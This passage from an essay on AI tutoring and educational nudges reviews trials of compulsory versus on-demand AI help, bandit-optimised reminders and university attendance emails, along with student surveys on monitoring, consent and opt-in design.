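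Interviews suggest why. A weaker student in the first experiment knew that going over mistakes was important but normally didn't because it was "difficult to implement", and the compulsory system made it happen. In the second, five of the six students interviewed from the bottom and middle thirds admitted they had only glanced at the feedback or read the problems without trying them. Stronger students studied their feedback sheets closely, and some turned them into personal notebooks.

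Dai and colleagues conclude that schools should give weaker students more compulsory support and stronger students more freedom. Some older research supports this. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) reports in its review that learners who know more or regulate themselves better benefit more from control, while less prepared learners are often overwhelmed by choice. The beginners' gain in Taipei is also consistent with Dai and colleagues' conclusion.

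The two experiments support that advice less firmly than the table might suggest. In the first, each third of each group had only 10 to 17 students, and the drop of 0.54 SD in the middle third comes from comparing 10 students with 17. Dai and colleagues also made 24 comparisons of the kind shown in the table. About one in twenty such tests is significant by chance, so one of the six significant results could well be due to chance, and there is no way to tell which.

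A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect. In the first experiment, the weakest students reported a drop of 0.31 SD in self-regulation with AI hints, not much smaller than the strongest students' drop of 0.48 SD. The experiment had too few students to show that compulsory help left the weakest students' self-regulation intact. In the second experiment, the strongest students gained 0.38 SD when they chose the kind of help and 0.31 SD when the algorithm chose it. Only the larger gain is significant, but the two are so close that there is little reason to prefer one arrangement.

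The experiments also differed in the material students received. Compulsory review brought back problems the student had already got wrong, while help on demand could include explanations and new problems. No experiment randomly assigned students between compulsory and on-demand help. In the first experiment, the weakest students improved about as much with the workbook's answers as with AI hints, though the result for answers alone just missed statistical significance. They may therefore have benefited mainly from redoing their mistakes on a schedule, which a teacher could arrange without AI.

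The autonomy results also need careful interpretation, because the questionnaires record how students see themselves. A lower score could mean that a student now relies on the system. It could also mean that she has realised from a stack of unread feedback sheets how little she plans her work, so her answers are more accurate but her habits haven't changed. In the second experiment, the weakest students who used the system made only about four requests each in five weeks, which seems too few to have made them dependent on it.

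### When help becomes a crutch

Stronger evidence of dependence comes from experiments that take the AI away and test what students can do. One of the best known is the high school maths study mentioned earlier, which Bastani and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Pupils who had used an unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam than pupils without AI, while those whose tutor had safeguards only matched the pupils without AI. According to Dai and colleagues, about 1,000 pupils took part, and both tutors, which ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, improved pupils' work during practice.

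Pupils using the unrestricted chatbot could decide at any moment to stop struggling and take the answer, while the guarded chatbot's designers had made part of that decision for them. The restriction served the goal of pupils who wanted to pass the exam, so this is fairly good evidence for weak paternalism about access to answers.

But the safeguards only prevented a loss on the exam and produced no gain, even though practice had gone better. On this evidence, a school that already has a good way to practise maths would have little reason to buy the guarded tutor. The result is more relevant to schools whose pupils will use a chatbot anyway. In the Taipei trial, which two of the same researchers worked on, all students had a guarded chatbot, and those whose problems were also adapted to them learned more.

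Dai and colleagues also describe an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024) in which 1,625 undergraduates used AI prompts while writing feedback on one another's work. Students tended to rely on the prompts, and the quality of their feedback fell when the prompts stopped. Having students monitor their own work partly made up for the loss. Adding self-monitoring to the AI prompts was not significantly better than the prompts alone, so it may help little while students still have the AI.

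A student who does poor work after AI support ends may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may still have it but not bother to use it. A single test after the support ends can't show which. Researchers would have to test students before the support starts, and again some weeks after it ends, to see whether they recover.

### When students simply get access

The University of Maryland's provost asked for a study of an AI assistant the university had built before offering it to all 40,000 students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). In autumn 2025, 15 professors picked at random from a group of 30 added the assistant to their classes, and the other 15 taught the same courses without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,379 undergraduates. In comparisons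 between classes in the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

A drop of 0.37 SD would put an average student behind about 64 percent of those without the assistant. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced existing learning activities. For example, a student who asks it to explain a topic may skip the reading and the discussion board. If so, adding an assistant may leave students with less practice even when nothing is removed from the course.

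However, the trial randomised only 30 professors, so a few strict graders in one group could have affected the result, and a course grade doesn't measure learning as well as a common exam. Less activity on the website is not necessarily harmful, since some students may have found what they needed faster, but the fall in grades makes that explanation less convincing.

In the Maryland trial, students who had the assistant as an extra option did worse than students who didn't. Both groups had plenty of freedom, so the result does not show that students choose badly and should have less control. It does count against the idea that a university respects students' autonomy, and does them no harm, if it provides a tool and lets them use it as they like.

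### When teachers assign the problems

Liu also studied Goblins, a maths practice website that about 6,000 pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose which problems each pupil got and could upload their own. An AI tutor helped pupils step by step, in text, in speech or on a virtual whiteboard. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

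This is a correlation. Keen pupils may both practise more and score higher, with or without Goblins. A pupil's use also partly reflects which teacher she had, because some teachers assigned Goblins to struggling pupils, some assigned it to whole classes, and others ignored it. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to follow it with a randomised trial.

Accelerate equates the 0.11 SD with about three extra months of learning, while Chung and colleagues equate the 0.15 SD gain in Taipei with six to nine months of schooling. At Accelerate's rate, the Taipei gain would be about four months. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", and comparisons between studies are safer in SD.

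Half the pupils reached two problems a week, which is striking because Barshay notes that, as a rule of thumb, only about 5 percent of students use educational software as recommended. However, two problems a week is a low bar, and only 6 percent of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week. Barshay thinks teachers' control over the assignments may have increased use. The tutor could also speak several languages and appeared as a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher, which may have made it more appealing.

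ASSISTments, an older maths platform where teachers also assign the problems, has produced strong results too. But Chung and colleagues point out that schools using it also received teacher training, which may explain part of those results.

Teacher control is a plausible explanation for the contrast between the two studies by Liu, but nobody has isolated its effect. The studies therefore can't show that AI tutors work when teachers stay in charge and fail when students are left alone with them. One study followed children practising maths, and the other followed undergraduates in subjects from English to biology. They also differed in design (one was correlational, the other experimental) and in how they measured success.

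### A trial of who decides

To isolate it, researchers would have to change who picks the next problem and keep everything else the same. Students in every group would have the same course, problem bank and guarded chatbot, and would do the same number of problems. A trial could randomly assign them to four groups:

- The system picks each problem.
- The teacher picks, after seeing the system's estimate of what the student knows.
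- The student picks, after seeing the same estimate.
- The system picks at first, then offers the student a short list, and by the end of term leaves the choice to her.

Teachers and students need to see the same estimate, because otherwise the trial would confuse the effect of who decides with the effect of what they know. Xie and colleagues separated these effects for learners but did not include teachers. A fifth group could receive the same problems, in the same order, that students in the third group had chosen. If the third group did better, the benefit would come from choosing rather than from the sequence.

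The trial would need two tests at the end. The first would be an exam without AI, like the one in Taipei. For the second, all students would study a new topic for three weeks with a large, unsorted set of problems and no recommendations, then take another exam. Researchers could see whether students pick problems at a suitable level, return to their mistakes and spread out their practice. They should also record how long students spend and how free they feel, since students may reasonably care about both.

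Defenders of steering should expect the system's group to do best on the first exam and at least as well as the others on the second. Defenders of learner authority can accept lower scores on the first exam from the group that chose, but if practice at choosing is as valuable as they think, that group should match or beat the others on the second. Supporters of guided choice should expect the handover group to come close to the best result on both. If the system's group did much better than the others on both exams, the claim that students need practice at choosing would be hard to defend, although students might still have a right to choose.

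Such a trial would need about 2,800 students, or 700 in each of the four groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 SD between two groups. Testing whether the effect differs by that much between beginners and experienced students would take about four times as many. Dai and colleagues had 10 to 36 students in each subgroup, so their advice to treat weaker and stronger students differently is better seen as a hypothesis to test in such a trial than as a rule for schools.

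The teacher's group would be the hardest to run. A teacher with thirty pupils can't pick every problem for each of them, so she would probably set a week's work at a time, while the system adjusts after every answer. That difference would make the comparison less tidy, but it reflects how teachers would use such a tool. Researchers could add a group in which the system picks the problems and the teacher can overrule it, and count how often she does.

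## Whether personalised reminders change what students do

Reminders are the mildest way for software to steer students, and universities and learning apps send them in huge numbers. In randomised trials at universities, they have mostly changed students' behaviour very little. Defenders of steering and Yeung both assume that reminders have a real effect. The defenders expect them to bring students back to their work, while Yeung worries that software that adapts them to each person will be hard to resist.

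### Deciding whom to remind

The simplest systems give each student a score and send a message when it falls below a threshold. TASO (2026), a British centre that tests what helps students in higher education, published trials at three universities that did this in 2024–25. East Anglia and Staffordshire used only attendance, flagging students who had attended less than 60 percent of their timetabled classes. Northumbria used a commercial model that also draws on grades, submitted work, log-ins to the course website and entry to buildings. The model predicts how likely a student is to stay on or finish, and Northumbria flagged anyone below 75 percent.

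The threshold depends partly on how many staff are available. East Anglia chose 60 percent to keep the number of cases manageable, according to TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of East Anglia)* (2026). One staff member would have liked a higher cut-off, but noted that it would give advisers more work.

Any threshold misses some students as well as raising false alarms. Suppose that a university has 1,000 students and 100 of them will disengage this term. Its flag catches 70 of them and wrongly picks out 180 others:

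| | Will disengage | Will not disengage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |

Only 28 percent of the flagged students needed a reminder, and 30 students who needed one didn't get it. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more students who need a reminder. The flag classifies 790 of the 1,000 students correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 79 percent accurate, even though flagging no one would be 90 percent accurate.

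False alarms also make it hard to tell whether reminders work. Suppose the university messages 250 flagged students, 70 of whom would otherwise disengage, and the message brings back one in ten of those 70. Then 63 disengage, and the rate in the flagged group falls from 28 percent to 25.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 3,900 flagged students in each of two groups. Finding that many would take about 31,000 students altogether, and few universities are that large.

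### Deciding what to send

Other systems learn which message to send by trying several. They often use a bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to divide her coins between testing them all and playing the one that has paid best so far. The algorithm similarly divides reminders between testing different messages and sending the one that has so far been best at getting whatever response the designer wants.

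*Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits* (Yanez, Liut and colleagues, 2022) tested Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, on weekly emails in which instructors encouraged students to manage their time. Suppose students have opened three of the first ten emails with subject line A and two of the first ten with subject line B. For each line, the algorithm randomly draws an opening rate that fits the results so far, then uses the line with the higher draw. The next email then has about a 68 percent chance of using line A. If the opening rates are still 30 and 20 percent after 100 emails with each line, that chance rises to about 95 percent.

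With this method, fewer students get the worse message during the test than in an ordinary trial, but the algorithm may drop a message too early after a run of bad luck. Yanez and colleagues therefore also consider sending some messages purely at random throughout.

*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, 2020) describes a well-known version from the language-learning app Duolingo. This version adapts the basic method to two features of daily reminders.

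Some messages suit only some learners. A message about a streak, a run of consecutive days of practice, is no use to a learner without one, so that option is "asleep", or unavailable, for her. Learners with streaks are also keener than average, so comparing them with all other learners would make the streak message look more effective than it is. The algorithm therefore compares learners who received a message with learners who could have received it but got a different one.

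The other feature accounts for messages getting stale. After sending a message, the algorithm lowers that message's score for the user, and the score then recovers over time. Suppose message A has a score of 5 and message B a score of 3, and that sending A lowers its score by 4 points, a penalty that halves every 15 days. The next day A's score is about 1.2, so the algorithm favours B. After 15 days both scores are 3, and after that A's is higher again.

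Yancey and Settles report that the algorithm raised the number of daily users by 0.5 percent and the retention of new users by 2 percent over what they call "a strong baseline". These gains matter commercially to a company with millions of users. They also give some idea of how powerful adaptive reminders are, which Yeung's argument leaves open. Choosing messages better brought back about one extra person for every 200 who were already coming. This does not measure the effect of sending reminders compared with sending none, which could be larger.

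### Coming back is not the same as learning

The algorithm learns from whether people return. Duolingo released data on 200 million of these reminders, sent over 35 days. The data include the message used in each reminder and whether the user "converted within 2 hours". The company also looked at broader results. According to Boykis, who writes a technology newsletter, these included the total number of lessons people completed and the share who were still opening the app some days later.

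Completing a lesson is a better sign of learning than opening an email, and someone who gives up Spanish after a week will not learn much of it. But a completed lesson does not always mean that a reminder led to more learning. A learner who practises at seven because of a reminder, instead of at nine as she had planned, counts as a success even though she has done no extra practice. So does a learner who repeats the easiest lesson to protect her streak. A message that makes people feel guilty may bring them back that night but make them like the language less. Boykis says one frequent Duolingo message "makes me feel super guilty every time", and Duolingo's *Hi it's Duo the AI behind the meme* jokes that most people have probably felt a bit guilty when they swiped a reminder away.

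Designers have a practical reason to use quick results. They can see the same evening whether a student did a lesson within two hours of a message, but an exam gives them only one result per student per term, after dozens of messages, so they cannot easily tell which messages helped. A university could reduce the problem by training the algorithm on quick results but judging it by a later test, comparing students who get reminders with a randomly chosen group who get none.

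### East Anglia: a short email against a long one

The East Anglia trial shows how much short-term and later results can differ. The university randomly divided 3,631 undergraduates into two groups, then emailed only the 1,213 who had attended less than 60 percent of their classes in the first five weeks of the autumn semester. The 600 in one group got the university's usual email of about 700 words, and the 613 in the other got a version of about 100 words. Both versions pointed out the student's low engagement, linked to support services, and included a form where students could confirm they had read the email and explain what was wrong.

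Twenty-eight percent of the students who received the short email filled in the form, compared with 8 percent of those who received the long one. A bandit algorithm rewarded for completed forms would soon have sent almost everyone the short version. But attendance for the rest of the semester was 0.4 percentage points lower with the short email, a difference that chance easily explains. The results make a gain of more than about two points unlikely. TASO also found no significant difference in how often students used the course website or whether they handed in work on time.

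Every flagged student in this trial received an email, so the trial can't show how emailing compares with sending nothing. Both emails may have helped equally, or neither may have helped. A rise in attendance after the emails would not show that they worked, because some students who miss classes in October are ill or moving house and come back without any prompting.

Two earlier TASO trials, at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam, have the same limitation. They compared students who received only an email with students who also got a phone call. According to Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit*, the two groups' later engagement was "pretty much identical". A university could conclude that it need not pay for the calls, but the comparison doesn't show whether the emails work.

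The emails may also have come too late. They started in the seventh week, and one student told interviewers that after missing the first two weeks "you start to feel like you can't attend anymore". An earlier message might work better, although basing it on only two weeks of attendance records would produce more false alarms.

### Staffordshire: a notification against none

TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) covers 2,277 first-year students, about half of whom could receive notifications through the university's app. In weeks 5, 7 and 9, the app notified students in that half whose attendance had fallen below 60 percent over the previous two weeks. The notification pointed them to their own engagement data and to support services. The other half could see the same data in the app but got no notification.

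Across both halves, 660 students fell below the threshold at least once. Of these, those in the notification group later attended 1.8 percentage points more of their classes and logged in to the course website slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 3.6-point fall in attendance to a 7.1-point rise, so a useful improvement is possible, though a dramatic one is ruled out.

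The university also mistakenly failed to notify 158 students who first fell below the threshold in the second period, and some of them may never have received a notification. The trial may therefore underestimate the effect of sending the notifications as planned.

One result could point to harm. Students in the notification group were five percentage points more likely to reach the university's next level of support, which is for those who attend less than 10 percent of classes and do not log in at all. This may be due to chance, since TASO tested several outcomes and the difference was not significant among all 2,277 students. But a university would be wrong to count the extra support as a success, since students reach that level by attending and logging in less.

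The students interviewed mostly liked the notifications. One said they "made me want to attend lessons more". Staff recalled another who was angry that the university was watching. Students can find a message motivating and still not act on it, so their approval is weak evidence that it changes what they do.

### Northumbria: two ways of finding students in trouble

Northumbria asked whether a survey or a predictive model was better at finding students who would respond to an offer of help. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) describes 13,122 students, just over half of those enrolled, who agreed to take part. The university randomly assigned them to three groups:

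- In the survey group (4,367 students), it flagged those who scored below 50 out of 100 on a short wellbeing questionnaire at enrolment.
- In the analytics group (4,367 students), it flagged those whom the model gave less than a 75 percent chance of continuing.
- In the control group (4,388 students), it sent no emails.

Flagged students in the first two groups received one email in October about either one-to-one support or an online self-help programme. Everyone else in those groups got a general email about wellbeing services. The main question was whether students sought help from the counselling team or the self-help programme by December.

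Hardly any more students sought help when they were sent emails. Among the 6,001 students at highest risk on either measure, who made up the main analysis, the share who sought help in each emailed group differed from the control group by only 0.4 percentage points, which is well within chance. The emails had no significant effect on withdrawals either. Students opened fewer than a fifth of the emails and clicked a link in about 2 percent. Flagged students opened nearly half of theirs, so the targeted emails attracted more attention, but they did not measurably increase requests for help.

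The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. TASO had expected 1,000 to 1,500 flagged students in each emailed group, but the survey group had only 692 and the analytics group only 421. With groups this small, the trial could reliably detect only moderate effects, of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD, and a single email is unlikely to have an effect that large.

Northumbria's earlier results had seemed much better. Self-referrals to its wellbeing services rose 20 percent after it sent students nudges, according to Nottingham Trent University's *Wellbeing Analytics Roundtable Notes*. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this rise would have happened anyway, for example because demand for counselling grows during term. In the later trial, 3.9 percent of the emailed students and 3.7 percent of the control group completed the counselling service's registration questionnaire. A 20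 percent increase on the control group's rate would have been about 4.5 percent. The trial provides no evidence of an effect that large, but it was too small to rule one out.

Northumbria's most useful finding is that the survey and the model mostly picked out different students. Across all three groups, the survey identified 2,086 students and the model 1,268, but only 261 were on both lists. The model would have missed seven out of eight of the students who reported poor wellbeing. If the two measures were unrelated, about 202 students would have been on both lists by chance. Women were more likely than men to be identified only by the survey, and men were more likely than women to be identified only by the model.

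Both lists may be accurate, since an unhappy student may attend every class and a happy one may skip lectures because she has a job. Wellbeing can also change between enrolment and October. But the model predicts who will leave, and a university that uses it to decide who should be offered counselling is treating it as a prediction of who is unhappy. A student who is behind because she never understood the mathematics needs a tutor, and if she gets an email about counselling, she may only conclude that the university has misunderstood her.

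### Results from larger trials

The three British trials are too small to settle whether reminders have a modest effect, but larger studies have also been disappointing. In *When Studying and Nudging Don't Go as Planned*, Oreopoulos, Patterson and colleagues (2018) had more than 9,000 college students use an online exercise to plan a weekly schedule with time to study, then sent them reminders and advice. The students' grades did not improve.

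That result matters for guided choice as well as for steering, because the students had made the schedules themselves, much like the student who writes her own reminder rule in September. The programme did not raise grades when everyone was included, but making a plan may still help someone who seeks it out because she knows she puts things off.

Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education*, tested short exercises with about 250,000 students in 247 online courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Some exercises asked students to plan when and how they would study. Earlier trials in a few courses had found large benefits, though Kizilcec and Cohen had found that these differed between cultures. The average effects in the new study were about a tenth of what the earlier work had suggested. Planning exercises made students more active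 in the first few weeks but did not raise the share who finished.

Kizilcec and colleagues also tested whether machine learning could work out which exercise would suit which student, and found little evidence that it could. This is a problem for personalised nudging. If an average effect is close to zero because a message helps some students and puts others off, a system that could tell them apart would be valuable. But finding out who benefits takes far more data than finding out whether students benefit on average, and here even a quarter of a million students were not enough. Methods have improved since 2020, and a language model can now write a separate message for each student, but a better-written message could still go to the wrong person.

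### What reminders are good for

Page and colleagues (2025) ran trials of a text-message chatbot at Georgia State University and found that it helped when its messages concerned specific administrative tasks. Reminders suit such tasks well because a student who has to send in a form by Friday knows exactly what to do, can finish it in one sitting, and may fail only because she forgot.

Low attendance is different because a student who has missed half her classes usually knows it. At East Anglia, the reasons for disengagement included poor health, long commutes, money problems and family duties, none of which an email removes. Even if an email gets her to one class, she has to decide again whether to attend the next.

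This is also why we can learn little about reminders from the success of automatic pension enrolment. Inertia keeps employees enrolled, whereas a reminder has to overcome inertia to get a student to revise. Automatically booking a student a meeting with a tutor would be much closer to the pension case, although she would still have to turn up.

Reviews of nudges in general also suggest caution. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 SD. Techniques that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, did better than reminders. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish trials that succeed. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) estimated that correcting for this would reduce the average to about 0.04 SD.

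DellaVigna and Linos (2022) took a different approach to the same problem in *RCTs to Scale*, comparing published academic trials with the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Nudges increased the targeted behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. The smaller effect is still clearly above zero, and can be worthwhile when a message costs almost nothing. These averages cover everything from energy bills to vaccinations, so they don't predict how well a particular reminder to a student will work. But they give a university good reason to expect smaller effects than those in the published trials.

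### Whether a reminder without benefits needs a defence

The usual argument for sending reminders to struggling students is that a small intrusion prevents a serious harm. The university monitors a student's attendance, draws a conclusion about her and interrupts her day, but the reminder may keep her from dropping out. If it does not make her more likely to stay, this argument fails. Good intentions do not justify the intrusion, at least once the university has evidence that the reminders do not work.

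Defenders can reply that a message this easy to ignore needs very little justification, and that even a tiny chance of helping might be enough. A student can delete an email in two seconds, and she is not obviously worse off for one she never opened. TASO itself advises universities not to dismiss light-touch nudges because of these three trials, since such nudges have worked elsewhere.

This seems right about a single message but is less convincing about the system behind it. TASO points out that the software may be expensive even though each nudge is cheap, and the money could have paid for tutors. The system also monitors students whether or not they open their email, and they may object to this on privacy grounds. Counsellors at Northumbria suspected that students received so many emails that they had stopped reading them. In the invented case above, 180 of the 250 messages go to students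 who did not need them, and each of these makes the next message a little easier to ignore, even if it is about an important deadline.

Wording can add to the drawbacks of reminders. One Northumbria student received emails about his attendance from an address labelled "student conduct", which made an offer of help look like the start of a disciplinary case.

A university can also defend a reminder as information, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour, as Weydner-Volkmann and Bär defend forecasts of poor results. If a student reads that her attendance is below the level the course requires and decides to stay away, the message has still served its purpose. This is a good defence of messages that report facts, such as "You have attended four of your last ten classes", which is accurate for everyone who gets it as long as the records are right. It does not cover a message that implies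 the recipient is struggling, if only 28 percent of the people who receive it are.

The same evidence weakens the case against reminders. Anyone who objects that reminders manipulate students has to assume that they work, and a message that most people ignore takes few decisions away from them. The worry about adaptive systems is still reasonable for apps that can test millions of messages a day, but much less so for a university that sends a single email.

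The failure of a mild measure is no evidence that a stronger one, such as a compulsory meeting, will succeed. A compulsory meeting also needs better evidence than an email, because it limits students in a way that an email does not. An East Anglia student favoured "forcing a meeting", because many students, the speaker included, "won't actively seek help, even if we need it". That request deserves weight, and a compulsory meeting would not go against the preferences of students who agree with it. But a member of staff there who had held around 500 meetings with students estimated that only about half followed through on their promises to re-engage.

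A university that wants to keep sending reminders could test their effect by withholding them from a randomly chosen half of its flagged students for a year. As long as nobody knows whether the reminders help, this doesn't deprive those students of a known benefit. Several universities could pool their results to have enough students to detect a small effect, and agree in advance how small an effect would lead them to stop sending reminders.

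## What students consent to and what they object to

Students may welcome a reminder even if it has no effect. On Dworkin's definition, help that a student wants is not paternalistic, however strongly it steers her, so a designer who knew what help each student wanted could avoid paternalism by providing it. Two studies from 2026 asked students what they want from AI tutors that detect when a student is struggling and intervene before she asks for help.

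### When a tutor may interrupt, and what it may watch

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* reports a survey of 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three public secondary schools in China. The researchers asked what an AI maths tutor should do if it could tell that a pupil was stuck:

- 52 percent wanted small hints first, then more help if necessary;
- 24 percent wanted help only when they asked for it;
- 20 percent welcomed reminders or help they had not asked for;
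- 3 percent wanted the tutor never to step in.

Nearly three-quarters of pupils would therefore let the tutor speak first, but in a class of 30 with the same split of views, about eight would not want it to.

Pupils accepted interruptions for fairly few reasons. Seventy-four percent wanted help when they got stuck partway through a problem, but only 23 percent wanted it when they were distracted. Pupils often blamed distraction on tiredness, and the most common remedy was to take a break. A tutor that tells a resting pupil to concentrate may therefore be interrupting her attempt to refocus.

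Pupils also distinguished between kinds of data. About three-quarters would let the tutor use their problem-solving steps or their frequent mistakes, 55 percent how long they had been stuck, and only 35 percent whether they were paying attention. They were much happier for software to monitor their work than to monitor them, which may partly explain why people welcomed unrequested help from the handwriting tutor, whose camera pointed at the page.

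### Hints, teachers and cameras

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), Han, Ma and colleagues showed 132 Australian university students six videos of a learning website. Three videos showed a hint on the screen, and the other three showed a message that a teacher would soon come over to help. The first two videos did not mention how the system knew that someone needed help. In the other four, students learned that AI was either tracking their gaze to detect attention or reading their faces to detect emotions.

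After each video, students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings were:

| Statement | Hint, sensing not mentioned | Teacher, sensing not mentioned | Hint, with sensing | Teacher, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could make learning easier | 3.91 | 3.29 | 2.88 | 2.23 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.48 | 2.58 | 1.86 |
| I feel anxious about using it | 2.22 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 4.50 |

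Students preferred the hint to the teacher's visit whether or not the video mentioned sensing. Once they knew about the sensing, even a hint made them about as anxious as a teacher's visit had before. It made no significant difference whether the system tracked their gaze or read their faces.

In written comments, 78 of the 132 students expressed discomfort at constant monitoring. One "would start coming to class wearing masks and sunglasses". Another would "have to act and force myself to look more attentive", which would distract the student and spoil the system's data. Students objected to the teacher's visit because they might not be ready for help, or because classmates would see that they were struggling. One wrote that "having a computer assume I need help is a little patronising", but thought a suggested hint could be useful.

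The effect of sensing is less certain than the table suggests, because the two videos that did not mention it always came first. Ratings may have fallen partly because students could compare the systems or had grown tired of them. The preference for hints is better supported, since Han and colleagues randomised the order of hints and teacher visits within each stage. But the teacher in the videos came over in person, and students might mind much less if a teacher who had seen an alert sent a private message instead.

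Han and colleagues also had each student compare six ethical concerns in pairs. Students rated having no choice about whether and how the technology is used as the greater concern in 78 percent of its comparisons, and losing control of private information in 70 percent. They rated the possibility that the technology might not help students learn as the greater concern in only about 40 percent. But they had just watched four videos about being monitored, and might have cared less about control if they had been thinking about an ordinary deadline reminder.

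As a remedy, Han and colleagues propose that the software alert the student before her teacher. It would tell her privately that she may be struggling, offer a tip, and only then ask whether she would like her teacher's help. Nobody has tested this, but it fits what students said in both studies. They are mostly open to unsolicited help, provided they can dismiss it and control who else finds out. The evidence that they want control over who finds out comes only from Australia, because the Chinese survey did not ask about alerts to teachers.

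Dworkin's definition also supports treating hints and alerts differently. An unwanted hint is at most a nuisance because a student can close it, but she cannot dismiss an alert once her teacher has read it. Jones's *Learning analytics and higher education* describes an American advising system, Beacon, that automatically alerts staff in a student's hall of residence if she says in a survey that she has trouble making friends. She may welcome a visit from them, but she did not request one by answering the survey.

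### Students differ

The average preference is a poor guide to what any particular student wants. In interviews about using their data to predict their success, 42 students at a university in Northern Ireland showed at least three attitudes. Some were naive and trusting, some cautious but willing to compromise, and some well informed and demanding. Students in the British trials of attendance messages differed similarly; one wanted compulsory meetings, while another resented the monitoring.

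Software can accommodate these differences by letting each student adjust its settings. But students who trust the university are probably the least likely to look at the settings, so the settings protect them least. The choice of defaults therefore still matters.

### How far to trust what students say they want

Both studies asked students about systems they had not used, so the students could not know how the tenth hint in an evening would feel or how quickly they would forget about a camera. Han and colleagues acknowledge that watching a video does not reproduce the experience of struggling with a task. The samples are also fairly small and not random. Teachers recruited the Chinese pupils, and the Australians came from Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

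Students' stated preferences may also differ from their behaviour. Only 3 percent of the Chinese pupils wanted a tutor to give them the answer when they were stuck, and more than half wrote, in their own words, that it should never do so. Yet the chess players with on-demand help knowingly relied on it too much. A survey may record what a pupil thinks on reflection or what she thinks her teachers want to hear, and she may want something else when she is stuck.

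Students can sincerely want something that hinders their learning. Most of the American pupils who compared maths worksheets preferred the less effective kind. In Han and colleagues' study, students wanted to avoid a teacher's visit partly out of embarrassment, and a student who is badly lost may be both the most embarrassed and the most in need of a teacher. Overriding her wish would be paternalistic, though it may be justified if it would teach her more.

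These limits matter most when surveys are used to choose a teaching method. They matter less for deciding what software may observe, because students know best whether a camera makes them anxious. Even so, 35 percent of the Chinese pupils would let a tutor use data about their attention, so no single rule would suit a whole class, and a university that wants to know what a particular student will accept has to ask that student.

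### Opt-in, opt-out and compulsory use

A university can make personalised help opt-in, opt-out or compulsory.

| | Who takes part | Whom it misses | How free the agreement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Students who notice the offer and accept it | Students who ignore the offer, including some who would have wanted the help | Free if refusing costs nothing |
| Opt-out | Nearly everyone, including students who never noticed | Students who refuse | Unclear, since silence can mean agreement, inertia or ignorance |
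| Compulsory | Everyone, at least officially | Students who comply without making an effort | The university does not ask for agreement |

In the trials described earlier, just over half of Northumbria's students agreed to take part. Fewer than half of the Chinese physics students who could ask for help ever did, although most used the feedback when it was compulsory. These figures come from very different settings, and joining a trial is not quite the same as accepting a service. Still, a university that relies on opt-in should expect to fail to reach many students.

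Students are also less free to refuse when the institution asking for their consent marks their exams. Havinen, Dang and Rousi, in *Ethical concerns and suggested mitigation strategies related to student-facing learning analytics dashboards*, reviewed 11 articles and found warnings that the university's power may make students feel forced to hand over data, for example during admission. They recommend that no student should have to choose between agreeing to data collection and giving up a course. A university could reduce the pressure further by not telling markers who refused, and by offering those students the same help in another way, such as a weekly drop-in session.

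Jones argues that control over personal information supports autonomy, and that a university reduces a student's autonomy when it hides what it does with her data. Jones proposes privacy dashboards, where students could see how the university uses their data and choose what to allow. A student could then let an AI tutor analyse her mistakes without letting it share them with her adviser. But dashboards would also give students more decisions to make, and many would probably leave the settings unchanged.

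The best rule therefore depends on what the software does. For hints based on a student's own work, opt-out seems enough, because most students welcome them and anyone can dismiss them. Opt-in suits alerts to a teacher better, because students often object to these and cannot retract them once they are sent. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär would be more cautious and make interventions opt-in generally. The drawback of opt-in alerts is that a student in serious trouble may never have agreed to them. A university could reduce this risk by asking her again when the software first detects a problem, since by then she would know what she was agreeing to.

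### Whether a nudge works after disclosure

Consent requires students to know what is happening to them. Experiments with defaults suggest that nudges can still work when disclosed, so a university may not have to choose between an effective nudge and an honest one. Yeung had suspected that disclosure would interfere with the effect. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. They told some people about the default before they chose and others afterwards, with a chance to revise their answers. The default still influenced people's choices in both cases.

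Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues found a similar result with real money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). Suggesting a default donation to climate protection raised contributions. Telling people that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

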